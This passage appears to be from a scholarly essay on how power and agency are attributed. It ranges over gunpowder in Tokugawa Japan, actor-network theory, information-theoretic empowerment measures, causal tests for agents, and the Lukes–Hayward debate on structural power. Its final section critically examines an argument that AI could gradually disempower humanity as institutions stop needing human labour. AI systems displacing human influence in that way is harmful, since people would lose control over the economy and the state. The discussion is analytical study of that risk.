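The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed that reply in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that both sides can be right, depending largely on the scale of the question. Someone who studies one invention over ten years will find people making choices, but comparing many societies over several centuries may show that such choices made little difference, because military and economic competition removed the societies that chose badly.

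Dafoe called his mechanism *military–economic adaptationism*. Some societies adopt a technology that makes them richer or better at fighting. Those that decline it fall behind, and either adopt it later to avoid defeat or are conquered by their rivals. Eventually all the surviving societies have the technology, including some whose members would have preferred a world without it. This can happen without invention following an inner logic and without anyone intending the result.

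It holds only when competition is strong, the technology gives a large advantage, and those who decline it have no other good defence. Bicycle design didn't affect whether a town could defend itself, so groups of cyclists had room to argue about it. Even in military matters, competition may leave much undecided. It might explain why both superpowers built nuclear missiles, but it doesn't explain the trend towards greater accuracy that MacKenzie describes, because the less accurate submarine missiles could also deter an attack.

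Tokugawa Japan is a good test of Dafoe's mechanism because its rulers restricted a weapon that was plainly useful. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. After defeating the other lords, the Tokugawa family brought gunsmiths under official control early in the seventeenth century and gradually ordered fewer guns. Noel Perrin used this history in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as evidence that a society can turn back from a technology. The historian David Howell has shown that villagers kept many guns, largely to protect crops from animals, so Perrin's title is an overstatement. But Japanese armies did little to improve their firearms for about two centuries.

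The rulers could do this because they had hardly any rivals. The other lords were under their authority, and no foreign power was trying to invade. That changed in 1853, when American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Ten years later, British ships bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the powerful Satsuma domain. Several lords hurried to buy modern weapons, and in 1868 a coalition using them overthrew the Tokugawa government.

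The timing fits Dafoe's mechanism, since the restriction lasted while competition was weak and collapsed within a few years of competition returning. But it had lasted for more than two hundred years. Japan also escaped the earlier arms race because one family had become strong enough to end it, so the course of military technology had an identifiable controller during that period.

Other research on gunpowder gives reasons to doubt how much competition explains. Morillo (1995) compared Japan with Europe in *Guns and Government* and concluded that stronger government, not the introduction of guns, was the main cause of their military revolutions. Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that competition alone cannot explain why Europeans took gunpowder technology further than anyone else. *Myths of military revolution* adds that European expeditions to Asia, Africa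 and the Americas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe.

All three count against a simple story in which guns and rivalry produced the modern state and European empires. They count less against Dafoe's argument, which requires only that societies cannot keep refusing a technology once rivals can use it to defeat them. He doesn't have to explain which society takes the lead. Kagoshima supports his claim, although one country's experience cannot show how often it holds.

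### The ends that remain

An arms race between two equally matched lords illustrates the kind of loss that a measure of power would have to capture. Suppose each has 1,000 gold coins and could pay for any one of a road (300), a shrine (500), a canal (800) or a school (1,000). If these are the only goals counted and each lord is certain to achieve whichever one he chooses, his goal-attainment power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once guns become available, each lord would prefer that neither had them, but neither dares to be the only one without them, so both spend 400 coins on guns. With 600 coins left, each can build only the road or the shrine, and his power falls to 1 bit.

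Both lords have lost half their possible projects. Neither has gained an advantage, because their guns cancel out. The gunsmiths are richer, but no gunsmith can end the race by refusing to sell, since the lords would buy elsewhere. If a stronger ruler disarmed both lords, or if they could trust each other to disarm, each would recover the canal and the school. A researcher looking for the agent who took these options would find nobody, but one who compared what the lords could achieve before and after the guns arrived would detect the loss.

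The total can be misleading when a technology also adds options, as most do. Suppose that before the snowmobile, a Skolt family could be sure of keeping tame reindeer, staying out of debt and living as its neighbours' equal. Afterwards it can be sure of none of these, but it can be sure of owning a telephone, owning a washing machine, working for wages and reaching the shops within an hour. Its goal-attainment power has risen from log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, to 2 bits. The family may consider the exchange good or terrible, but it would have to name the goals it gained and lost to explain why.

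Reverse adaptation also affects the list of goals. If a researcher asks the family's grandchildren what they might want from life, they may not mention tame reindeer, and judged by their list, the family has lost nothing.

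## Agency shared between people and things in actor-network theory

In the 1980s the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and their British colleague John Law argued that sociologists should not hesitate to say that things act. Most people would hesitate to say this of the snowmobile, even though it changed how the Skolt Sámi lived. The three sociologists' approach, *actor-network theory*, is a way of studying how people and things together produce results that none of them could produce alone. According to *What has become of critique*, Latour rejected the name in 1999 and accepted it again six years later.

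An *actant* is anything, human or not, that affects a course of action. Callon and Latour borrowed the term from the study of narrative, where a magic sword can advance the plot just as a prince can. An actant doesn't need intentions, but it must affect what others can do.

Callon's rule of *generalised symmetry* requires an observer to describe people and things in the same terms. He aimed it at fellow sociologists who treated every scientific claim as open to question but explained scientists' agreements by class interests or professional norms, which they took as settled. Sociologists argue about class at least as much as biologists argue about shellfish, so he thought that explanations should take neither society nor nature as settled.

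### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon (1986) applied the rule to an attempt to farm scallops in Brittany, using the project's papers and about twenty interviews. In the 1970s starfish, cold winters and year-round dredging had almost wiped out the scallops at Brest. Catches in St Brieuc Bay were also falling, but more slowly. In spring and summer the scallops there lose their coral, the roe that customers like, so the boats stayed in port for half the year.

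Three researchers had been to Japan, where scallop farmers hung collectors in the sea. Larvae attached themselves to these and grew in safety until they were big enough to sow on the seabed. But the Japanese farmers raised a different species, and nobody knew whether Breton larvae would attach themselves to anything.

*Translation* is Callon's word for the process by which the researchers tried to draw everyone else into their plan. It covers both moving others from their existing course and expressing what they want in one's own words. Callon divided the process into four stages, which can overlap.

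In *problematisation*, the researchers defined the other parties and their needs. The fishermen needed a long-term income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops had to survive. All of this supposedly depended on finding out how the larvae attached themselves. The researchers had made their project an *obligatory passage point*, a step that every party had to take to reach its goal.

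*Interessement* means placing something between an ally and whatever might draw it away. For the larvae, this was a fine-meshed bag that kept starfish out. For the fishermen's representatives, it was meetings and graphs of the declining stock, and for the scientists, it was conference papers.

The researchers then had to get the others to accept their roles, which Callon called *enrolment*. The larvae took the most work, because tides disturbed the lines and collectors made of straw or broom let too little water through. Other scientists accepted the results on condition that the researchers acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.

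In the last stage, *mobilisation*, a few individuals represent many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. Callon compared counting the larvae to counting votes. By November 1974, the three researchers could speak in a lecture theatre in Brest on behalf of the scallops and all the people involved.

The alliance then broke down. In later years the collectors came up empty, which the researchers blamed on water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good year were growing in a protected part of the bay until, one Christmas Eve, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up. Other scientists, the researchers' director and the organisations that had agreed to pay for the work became sceptical. The researchers altered their equipment and started a campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon notes that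 by 1984 the fishermen had organised themselves and were each earning about £25,000 a year after expenses, for five hours' work a week over six months.

The researchers had power over the bay's future only while the larvae and the fishermen behaved roughly as the researchers had predicted. Callon described both groups' failure to do so as dissidence and betrayal, but he told readers not to attribute human motives to the scallops. The empty collectors ruined the plan just as the fishermen did, whether the cause lay in the larvae's genes or elsewhere.

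### Power as a result

Latour (1986) concluded in *The power of associations* that someone who merely has power has not yet changed anything, and that when they use it, other people carry out the action. Amin Gemayel was officially in charge of Lebanon during its civil war, but he had little power in practice because few people acted on his orders. On this view, power is the result of many people's compliance, so it cannot explain why they comply.

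Latour contrasted two accounts of how an order travels. In one, the order carries a force from its source and keeps going until something resists it. In the other, it moves only because each person passes it on for their own reasons, usually changing it. On this second account, the four-hundredth person in the chain matters as much as the first. Steinbeck's tractor driver followed the bank's order because he wanted three dollars a day, and without a driver it would not have been carried out.

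But the driver answered that if he stopped, another man would be on the tractor. A person's compliance gives them little influence if someone else is ready to take their place, so a researcher has to find out how easily each link in the chain can be replaced. Latour's conclusion is also too strong when compliance is considered over time. The farmers under the water board obeyed partly because they had seen everyone obey before. Past compliance can therefore help to explain present compliance, though researchers still have to explain how it started.

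Latour gave part of that explanation himself. Baboons have little besides their bodies to maintain their relationships, so they have to keep renewing those relationships. People also have walls, uniforms and written records, which can go on affecting behaviour after a meeting has ended.

### The weight on the key

Latour's best-known example of this shared agency is a hotel key, which he discussed in an essay in *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991). In Keymolen's retelling, guests in Paris were thinking about the city and often forgot to hand in their keys when they went out. Goodwin and Kuehn, in *Latour's Hotel Keys*, list the manager's remedies as a spoken reminder, a sign and a heavy weight attached to the key, all of which count as actants. Latour called the manager's aim a *programme* and the behaviour of guests who walked off with their keys an *anti-programme*.

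Hotel guests who ignore the manager's sign asking them to return their keys still hand them in, because each key is attached to a heavy metal weight they don't want to carry. Latour would call this a translation, since the manager's wish to recover the keys has become the guests' wish to get rid of the weight.

The example also involves *delegation*, which means handing a task to another actant, often a thing. In *Where are the missing masses*, Latour (1992) suggested finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. Without the weight, the manager might have to stand at the exit and ask every guest for the key. The same paper discusses a mechanism that does a porter's job by closing the door behind people. If its spring is stiff, it also keeps out people too frail to push against it, which a porter would presumably not do.

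In actor-network theory, people and things share agency, but Latour (1999) denied that the network was "an anonymous field of forces". A researcher should be able to identify each sign, weight, clerk and guest that contributed. Most talk of dispersed power does not meet this standard. Applying it would expose some cases in which blaming "the system" hides a particular person's role.

### Do things act?

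The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked the approach in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). If Callon states as fact that the larvae did not attach themselves, he has to rely on marine biologists, since he isn't one himself, and this restores to scientists the authority that sociologists of science had been questioning. If he means only that the biologists reported this, he is writing about what people said, and the scallops no longer have a part in his account. Collins and Yearley thought Callon's study was an ordinary account of a research project, written in a new vocabulary.

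Callon and Latour replied in the same volume, in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bath School!* They argued that their critics assumed every explanation must lie with either nature or society, whereas Callon and Latour wanted to study how people come to classify events as natural or social. At the start of the project, nobody knew what the larvae would do or what the fishermen really wanted. Both answers emerged over the same few years, and an observer who favoured one kind of explanation from the start would miss how that happened.

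The reply is a good defence of symmetry as a rule for describing an unfinished dispute, but it is less help in explaining why the collectors were empty. Collins and Yearley exaggerated the need to defer to experts, since anybody can see an empty net. However, only someone who understands scallops can judge whether cold water was the cause or whether the first year had been a fluke, and on this Callon just lists the researchers' suggestions. Latour later made more modest claims for the approach. In a dialogue in *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005), a professor tells a student that it is a method, "and mostly a negative one at that".

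Langdon Winner's *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993) makes a different complaint about this approach and about the social construction of technology more generally. These researchers follow the people who shape a technology, so they tend to overlook those who are affected by it but had no say in it. Callon's method is open to this charge because he included only the actors that his three researchers mentioned. A study of the tractor that followed its engineers in the same way might never have mentioned the tenant farmer. The rule of symmetry allows a researcher to start with the tenant but gives no reason to do so.

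### Where the guest ends and the key begins

Actor-network theorists can leave open where one actant stops and another starts. But anyone calculating empowerment has to draw a boundary around the agent, and the result depends on where they draw it.

Suppose a guest is in the lobby with her key. In ten minutes she could be in her room, in the lobby or on the street. She needs the key to get into her room, but in the lobby or on the street she could either have it with her or have left it at the desk. If the key is counted as part of her environment, she can bring about five distinguishable results, and her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the key is counted as part of her, as a hearing aid might be, it goes wherever she goes, so there are only three results and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even though the woman, the key and the hotel are the same.

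Suppose she leaves the key at the desk, and the clerk locks it in a drawer and goes to lunch. She can then reach only the lobby and the street, so on the first boundary her empowerment falls to 1 bit. On the second boundary, the researcher can't compare the agent's empowerment with and without the key, because the key is part of the agent.

Attaching the weight changes neither of the original figures, since the guest can still walk out with the key in her coat. The influence that interested Latour appears only when the researcher looks at the manager. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 per cent of guests hand in a light key and 90 per cent hand in a heavy one. If the manager chooses which kind to give a guest and sees whether it comes back, the manager's empowerment is 0.40 bits.

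But the calculation uses only the two percentages. It would also give 0.40 bits if a supplier chose the weights, or if a researcher fitted them according to a coin toss, so one could equally call the result the power of the weight. Like Callon's vocabulary, the mathematics applies equally to people and things, and the researcher decides to credit the manager.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that would distinguish the manager from the weight. It defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

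In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares. It moves the way it chose three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so the mouse does best to go right and gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and gave the mouse time to learn this, it would switch. If they made the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it got cheese, it would stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cares about the cheese and not about the square. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

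The manager passes this test because, if guests started keeping the weighted keys as souvenirs, a manager who noticed would take the weights off. The weight fails because it would not change by itself. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a thermostat. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep operating it as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat counts as an agent only when combined with the process that created it. This is close to Latour's idea of delegation, except that the test identifies which part of the combination adapts. For the same reason, an AI system whose behaviour is frozen after training generally fails the test, while the training process passes. A system that could read about the change and act on it would presumably pass.

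Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions. One is that every agent does the best it can for its goals in all circumstances, which people often don't do. Researchers must also be able to change how the world responds to an action and let the agent find out, which is practical with a mouse or a computer simulation but hardly with a bank.

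The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a decision but includes something the decision directly affects, the procedure will label that thing as the decision. Suppose a researcher records the weights, the returned keys and the hotel's costs but leaves out the manager. The weights will seem to come and go according to how guests respond, so the procedure will treat fitting them as a decision that nobody in the model makes. Leaving out the person in charge can therefore make that person's hidden power seem to belong to a thing.

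The procedure can also merge separate agents, such as a person and a robot, by assigning all their decisions to a single agent when they pursue exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, but whether a set of people can ever count as one agent is a harder question, discussed in a later section.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that identifying an agent always depends on choices the observer makes. They start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue them. Judging any of these requires a prior choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or not, depending on what they are doing. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly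 as if that were its goal, and any behaviour is consistent with valuing every outcome equally, so the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals to take seriously. Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a *reference frame*.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured from the platform into one measured from another train. Nobody has a comparable rule for converting the guest's 2.32 bits into 1.58. Until someone finds one, researchers comparing an agent's power before and after a change need to keep the boundary fixed and state where they drew it. Abel and colleagues mention that a frame could be chosen by how well it helps people predict or explain what happens, but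 they don't develop the idea.

These methods therefore presuppose a frame, so they don't answer the actor-network challenge on that point. But Callon's study also has a frame, since he began with three researchers, set aside why they acted, and let them determine which other actors would appear. Within a stated frame, the causal test gives a reason to hold the manager, rather than the weight, responsible for a guest's aching shoulder. Actor-network theorists deliberately give up that reason when they treat people and things symmetrically.

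Engineers who build software agents also draw such boundaries, and theirs may be hard to move. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that today's conventions will determine where authority and responsibility lie in these systems. Developers who state what an agent may do only in its written instructions are relying on something like the hotel's sign. They could instead build limits into the software that apply before the agent acts, but this becomes much harder once thousands of other programs depend on the original design.

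## Whether power must belong to someone

Actor-network theorists say the weight on a hotel key is partly responsible for guests returning it. Many social scientists object that only people do anything in society, so power must belong to people. But one can hold that only agents have power without holding that individuals explain everything in society. The British sociologist Steven Lukes defends the first idea and rejects the second.

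### Explaining society by its members

*Methodological individualism* is the rule that social scientists must explain social events by showing how they result from what individuals do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* (2005), Max Weber introduced it. To explain a bank run, someone following Weber would describe depositors who heard a rumour, feared for their savings and queued to withdraw them. This explanation can assume that the depositors already live in a society with banks, so the rule doesn't require anyone to imagine people without a society, as Hobbes did when he pictured men springing up fully grown like mushrooms.

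The philosopher Karl Popper used the rule against theories in which nations or classes have a destiny of their own. His student John Watkins allowed "half-way" explanations, such as one that explains inflation by full employment. But he thought economists reached "rock-bottom" only when they could deduce the inflation from the beliefs, resources and relations of individuals, who might remain anonymous.

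Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as a fact about an individual. Some such facts, like the state of a person's brain, involve nothing social. Others, like aggression, involve a mind but no society. Cooperation, esteem and power require some social setting but no particular institution, while cashing a cheque requires a bank and voting requires an election.

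Nobody has explained a bank run by the depositors' nervous systems. Nor has anyone explained one by fear alone, since frightened people in a society without banks would do something else. Explanations based on cooperation or esteem go further, but cooperation and esteem are much the same everywhere, so they can't explain why institutions differ. Lukes therefore found it implausible that facts of these kinds could supply every rock-bottom explanation. Facts about people cashing cheques might do so, but describing what the depositor did already involves referring to the bank, so the bank is still part of the explanation. Lukes called the rule "harmless, but also pointless" if it allows facts like these.

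His criticism shows that the rule can't justify rejecting other explanations, but the rule can still be good advice. Someone who says that unemployment caused a riot should be able to say roughly who became angry and why.

In *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, List and Spiekermann (2013) try to reconcile methodological individualism with *holism*, the view that some explanations must refer to social wholes. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that the best explanation is at the social level when a social pattern would persist even if the individuals behind it changed.

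The eviction in Steinbeck's novel fits this description. It would have happened whichever driver took the job, but no driver would have come if the bank had kept its tenants.

Some philosophers even deny that facts about individuals settle all the social facts. For example, a frozen-food company can become insolvent overnight because its freezers fail while all its employees are asleep. *Rescuing Ontological Individualism* defends the individualist view against materialist critics, arguing that the debate has drifted from the philosophy of science towards the metaphysics of ordinary objects. The outcome matters little for power, since physical objects such as freezers aren't agents who could have it.

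List and Spiekermann's argument doesn't settle who has power either. The bank's policy may best explain the eviction whether its directors could have changed that policy or would have lost the bank by trying.

### Structures that people keep in being

The *agent–structure problem* is how to explain what people do by their circumstances, and those circumstances by what people do, without treating either as a fixed starting point. Anthony Giddens, the sociologist who criticised Parsons for neglecting the people subject to power, proposed an answer in *Central Problems in Social Theory* (1979) and *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He held that structure is both a condition and a result of action. An English speaker relies on a grammar she didn't invent, and by speaking she helps to keep it in use. A family that buys a house in a suburb because prices there stay high also helps to keep them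 high.

Alexander Wendt brought this idea to the study of international relations in *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987). He compared two schools that called their theories structural. Neorealists took states as given and treated the international system as a set of constraints on their choices. World-system theorists held that the capitalist world economy had produced the states. Wendt argued that neither school recognised that states and the system make each other. Neorealists therefore had trouble explaining where states and their interests came from, while world-system theorists treated the system as separate from what states do.

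This is useful advice for a historian of the housing market, who can study how buyers and prices shaped each other over decades, but it doesn't show who has power over the market this year.

In *Rethinking Agency*, Coole argues that the debate over agents and structures has stalled because both sides assume that only rational individuals have agency. She suggests looking for particular capacities, such as the ability to produce effects and enough reflection to care what they are, without assuming who or what has them. She finds some of these capacities in bodily habits. A person who sincerely believes in equality may still show aversion through tone of voice or by not meeting someone's eye. She also expects to find such capacities in interactions between people. But a housing market is a doubtful case by her criteria, because it affects people without any concern for the effects.

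### What the concept of power is for

In their dialogue, Hayward and Lukes approach the dispute by asking why anyone needs a concept of power. Lukes's argument runs as follows:

1. People attribute power partly in order to fix responsibility for what happens.
2. Only agents who could have acted differently can be responsible.
3. Power therefore belongs only to agents who could have acted differently.

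For Lukes, an agent can be an organisation, can have power it never uses, and can exercise power by failing to act or by producing effects it didn't intend. But he calls a person powerless if their circumstances leave them only one possible course, since they merely pass on the pressure of those circumstances.

The argument's weak point is that Lukes treats assigning responsibility as only part of why people need the concept of power. Following the philosopher Peter Morriss, he says they also need it for practical purposes and for judging societies. An intelligence agency deciding whom to bribe has to identify a person or group with power. But someone judging a society may want to know how far its citizens can meet their own needs, and can find that out without identifying anyone responsible. Lukes therefore gives a good reason to look for responsible agents, but he doesn't show that every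 use of the concept requires one.

Clarissa Hayward, an American political scientist, argues from a different purpose:

1. People study power in order to criticise and change significant, unequal limits on freedom.
2. Some of these limits are social in origin and could be changed, though no agent is to blame for them.
3. The concept of power should therefore cover limits that have no responsible author.

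Lukes accepts that such limits exist and deserve attention, but he denies that we must call them power to study or oppose them. A doctor fighting cholera has to study drains but doesn't have to call them a disease. This is a good reply to Hayward's argument as it stands. Hayward also needs to show that people neglect these limits when the concept of power excludes them.

She offers some evidence from the law. As she describes it, the United States Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren allowed people to win discrimination cases by showing a pattern of discriminatory effects. Later courts required proof that a public official had intended to discriminate. Under the later rule, people who can show a pattern but not a culprit get no remedy. This shows that insisting on a culprit can do harm, although the harm here comes from what judges require, not from what scholars mean by "power".

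### Housing and a hurricane

American housing segregation began with decisions that Lukes's account describes well. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes, but less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African-Americans. The agency gave good ratings only to properties in segregated neighbourhoods. Its officials could have written different rules, so by Lukes's test they had power.

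When Hayward and Lukes wrote, in 2007 and 2008, no federal agency discriminated in this way, but the pattern remained. The programme had given white families homes and an interest in protecting the value of those homes. Suburbs could also make their own land-use rules and spend their taxes only on residents. A suburb that bans blocks of flats keeps out people who would have to rent, and those people then have no vote on the ban. An official who wants to lift the ban answers to homeowners and must compete with neighbouring suburbs for wealthy residents.

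Lukes says that this official still has power to the extent that she could make a difference, alone or in alliance with others. He adds that people who could help put something right are responsible for doing so even if they didn't cause it. This brings him close to Hayward. If a limit on freedom can be changed, some set of people must be able to change it.

Lukes and Hayward still seem to differ over people who could change something together but are not organised to do so. Suppose that thousands of homeowners in separate suburbs could agree to share their taxes with the city. If the possibility of agreement gives them power, Lukes's account covers nearly all of Hayward's cases. If they must already be organised to have power, as Lukes's reference to "specifiable" actors suggests, a limit can be changeable even though no existing agent has the power to change it. A later section discusses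 when a group is organised enough to count as an agent.

Lukes's other case is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005 after the federal levees failed. Defence officials in Washington hesitated to send combat troops, saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. But Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defence, said that the Pentagon could physically have sent them without the governor's consent. He objected that this would have been wrong because the troops had no training in law enforcement, so by Lukes's test he was describing a choice not to send them.

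Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff, was also asked to wait. His governor wanted him to hold back food, water and a rescue team until someone formally requested them, and he refused. Finding someone in a similar position who acted differently is a good way to check a claim of helplessness. It isn't decisive here, because a sheriff sending supplies took a smaller legal risk than the Pentagon would have taken by sending soldiers.

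Two years later, rents in New Orleans had nearly doubled. The city housing authority approved the demolition of 4,000 damaged public housing units, and the federal emergency agency was closing its trailer camps. Identifiable bodies made these decisions, so Lukes's account explains them better than it explains the suburbs. It explains less well why the people the storm left homeless were mostly poor and black, since no decision made that week had put them in that position.

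### Blame and shared responsibility

Lukes warns that powerful people can escape responsibility by blaming the system. After the hurricane, some politicians complained about a "blame game", and a cover of *Time* magazine called the disaster a system failure. Lukes thinks attributing power to agents forces the public to ask what each official could have done.

Hayward acknowledges the danger but warns against the opposite excuse. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout defended the division of American cities into many small governments, because people could choose the taxes and services they wanted by moving house. Hayward imagines a follower of his arguing that nobody planned the resulting inequality, so nothing is wrong with it. That argument assumes that families who can't afford a good suburb prefer a bad one. It also relieves everyone who benefits of the duty to change the arrangement.

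Iris Marion Young wanted to describe that duty without accusing anyone. She distinguished liability, which looks back to find who was at fault, from a political responsibility that people share because they take part in the process that produced an injustice. Her example in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is Sandy, a fictional single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy finds another flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she has spent her money on a car she needs to get to work. She and her children may become homeless even though everyone she has dealt with has acted lawfully and some have been kind to her.

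In Young's view, nobody has wronged Sandy, but everyone who takes part in the housing market should join with others to change it. She thought blame would make people defensive when they needed to cooperate. Martha Nussbaum objected in her foreword to the book that this only postpones blame, because people who have a duty to act and don't are later at fault for their inaction.

Nussbaum seems right about this, although people would be at fault for failing to help reform the market, not for making Sandy homeless. A duty shared by millions is also easy for each of them to ignore. Young thought that people with more power over the process should do more. This is sensible, but it still requires finding out who those people are.

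### Domination without a dominator

Political philosophers in the *republican* tradition have had a similar debate about domination. They hold that a person is unfree when someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he never uses it. Their usual example is a slave whose kindly master lets her do as she likes all her life. She is still unfree because she acts only with his permission.

Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), holds that only a person or an organised group can dominate, not a system. A slave watches her master's mood and takes care not to offend him, because her life depends on what he wants. People can't depend on a price in this way, because it has no wishes to satisfy or offend. Pettit accepts that impersonal obstacles can leave people with fewer choices, but he regards this as a different misfortune.

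William Clare Roberts argues in *Marx's Inferno* (2017) that there can be domination without a dominator. He reads Karl Marx as a kind of republican who thought that the market dominates everyone in it, including employers. Prices depend on what other people decide to buy, sell and produce, and those people don't have to answer to anyone for the effects.

Marx's *Capital* (1867) gives the example of twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, that asked in 1863 for a law limiting children's working hours. They said that competition prevented them from limiting the hours voluntarily. Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year.

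Pettit can say that each child had a dominator, namely the employer who could dismiss him. But if no employer could shorten the hours alone and stay in business, a kinder employer would have changed little, and Roberts can explain this better. Pettit could reply that the employers merely had fewer options, and that Parliament could have acted earlier. His distinction between being at someone's mercy and having few choices is worth keeping, but a reformer who looked only for dominators would have missed the competition that kept the hours long.

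The formal measures, by contrast, can miss the slave's dependence on her master. A modeller who knows that the kindly master never interferes will include this in the model of his behaviour, and the slave's goal-attainment power may then be as high as a free woman's. To detect her dependence, the modeller would have to repeat the calculation with a master who does interfere. The effects of competition can be detected without this extra step, because they already reduce what people can achieve. Measures that require an agent can therefore be better at detecting the effects of Roberts's market than the power of Pettit's master.

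### A loss without a matching gain

Suppose a family that has to rent can live in the city or in any of seven suburbs. If it can reliably move to whichever place it chooses, it has eight distinguishable outcomes and an empowerment of 3 bits. Over the next few years, each suburb bans rented flats for its own reasons and without consulting the others. The family can now live only in the city, so its empowerment is 0.

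No council has gained the 3 bits that the family lost. Each council could allow or prevent rented flats in its suburb before the bans and can still do either afterwards, so its empowerment, measured only by whether the suburb has rented flats, is 1 bit throughout. A researcher can therefore attribute a loss to the family without attributing a matching gain to anyone.

Dividing the responsibility is harder. The first ban reduces the family's options from eight to seven, a loss of 0.19 bits. The last reduces them from two to one, a loss of 1 bit, although that council has done exactly what the first one did. Splitting the total loss equally would assign 0.43 bits to each council. The measure gives the total, but dividing it among the councils requires a separate principle of fairness.

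Someone could also have had power over the result without gaining anything. Every council could have acted differently, and once all seven bans are in place, any one council could give the family back 1 bit by lifting its own. Lukes could call the councils powerful, and Hayward could add that the way the metropolis is divided is itself a form of power, while both accept the same figures for the family. A researcher would have to look beyond the seven councils before calling the loss dispersed, because American suburbs get their zoning powers from the states, and a state legislature could have prevented the whole loss with a single law.

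## The argument that humanity could be disempowered without a powerful AI

The renting family shut out by seven suburban councils still had some leverage, because landlords in the city wanted its rent and employers wanted its labour. Steinbeck's tenants had never had much say, but landowners who needed them to bring in the crop had to leave them enough to live on. The tenants lost that leverage once one man on a tractor could do the work of twelve or fourteen families.

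Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could put nearly everyone in the tenants' position. Their argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by acting on them, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
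4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Voting, boycotting a company and going on strike are forms of explicit influence. Implicit influence works without anyone intending it. For example, a king who needs healthy soldiers has a reason to keep his peasants fed, whether or not they can petition him. The two kinds overlap, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. But this also means that nobody has direct evidence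 of what would happen in such a society.

Retired people pose a difficulty for the second premise. They do little paid work and rarely serve in armies, yet governments in many democracies hesitate to cut their pensions. Explicit influence can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. A defender of the premise could answer that workers support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. It is unknown whether votes would protect people as well if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

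### How institutions could come to need people less

In the United States, about 60 per cent of gross domestic product pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show that today's economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people. The figures overlap because wages pay for much of the spending.

These figures support the claim that the economy depends on people, but they are weak evidence of how much control people have over it. The 70 per cent counts dollars, so one yacht can count for as much as the groceries of thousands of families. Kulveit and colleagues also describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, although the US government's series for the business sector has fallen by several percentage points since 2000. If the share barely moved while tractors and computers arrived, one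 could conclude that workers will adapt to AI too.

They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate, whereas AI might do both. This is a fair reason to expect a difference, but it requires AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work. The argument therefore depends on very capable technology, even though it doesn't require a single dominant system or a sudden leap in ability.

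Employers would have several reasons to use AI in place of workers. They can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They also pay taxes on workers' wages and have to follow safety rules that don't apply to software. Students may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, leaving employers with fewer people to hire. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions could remove human judgement simply because they regard it as a slow and expensive step. If so, even an office with no competitors might remove it.

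Wages may give little warning of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, because the remaining tasks still need people and everything else has become cheaper, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If the model is right, a decade of rising wages would not be evidence against the argument, which also makes the argument harder to test in advance.

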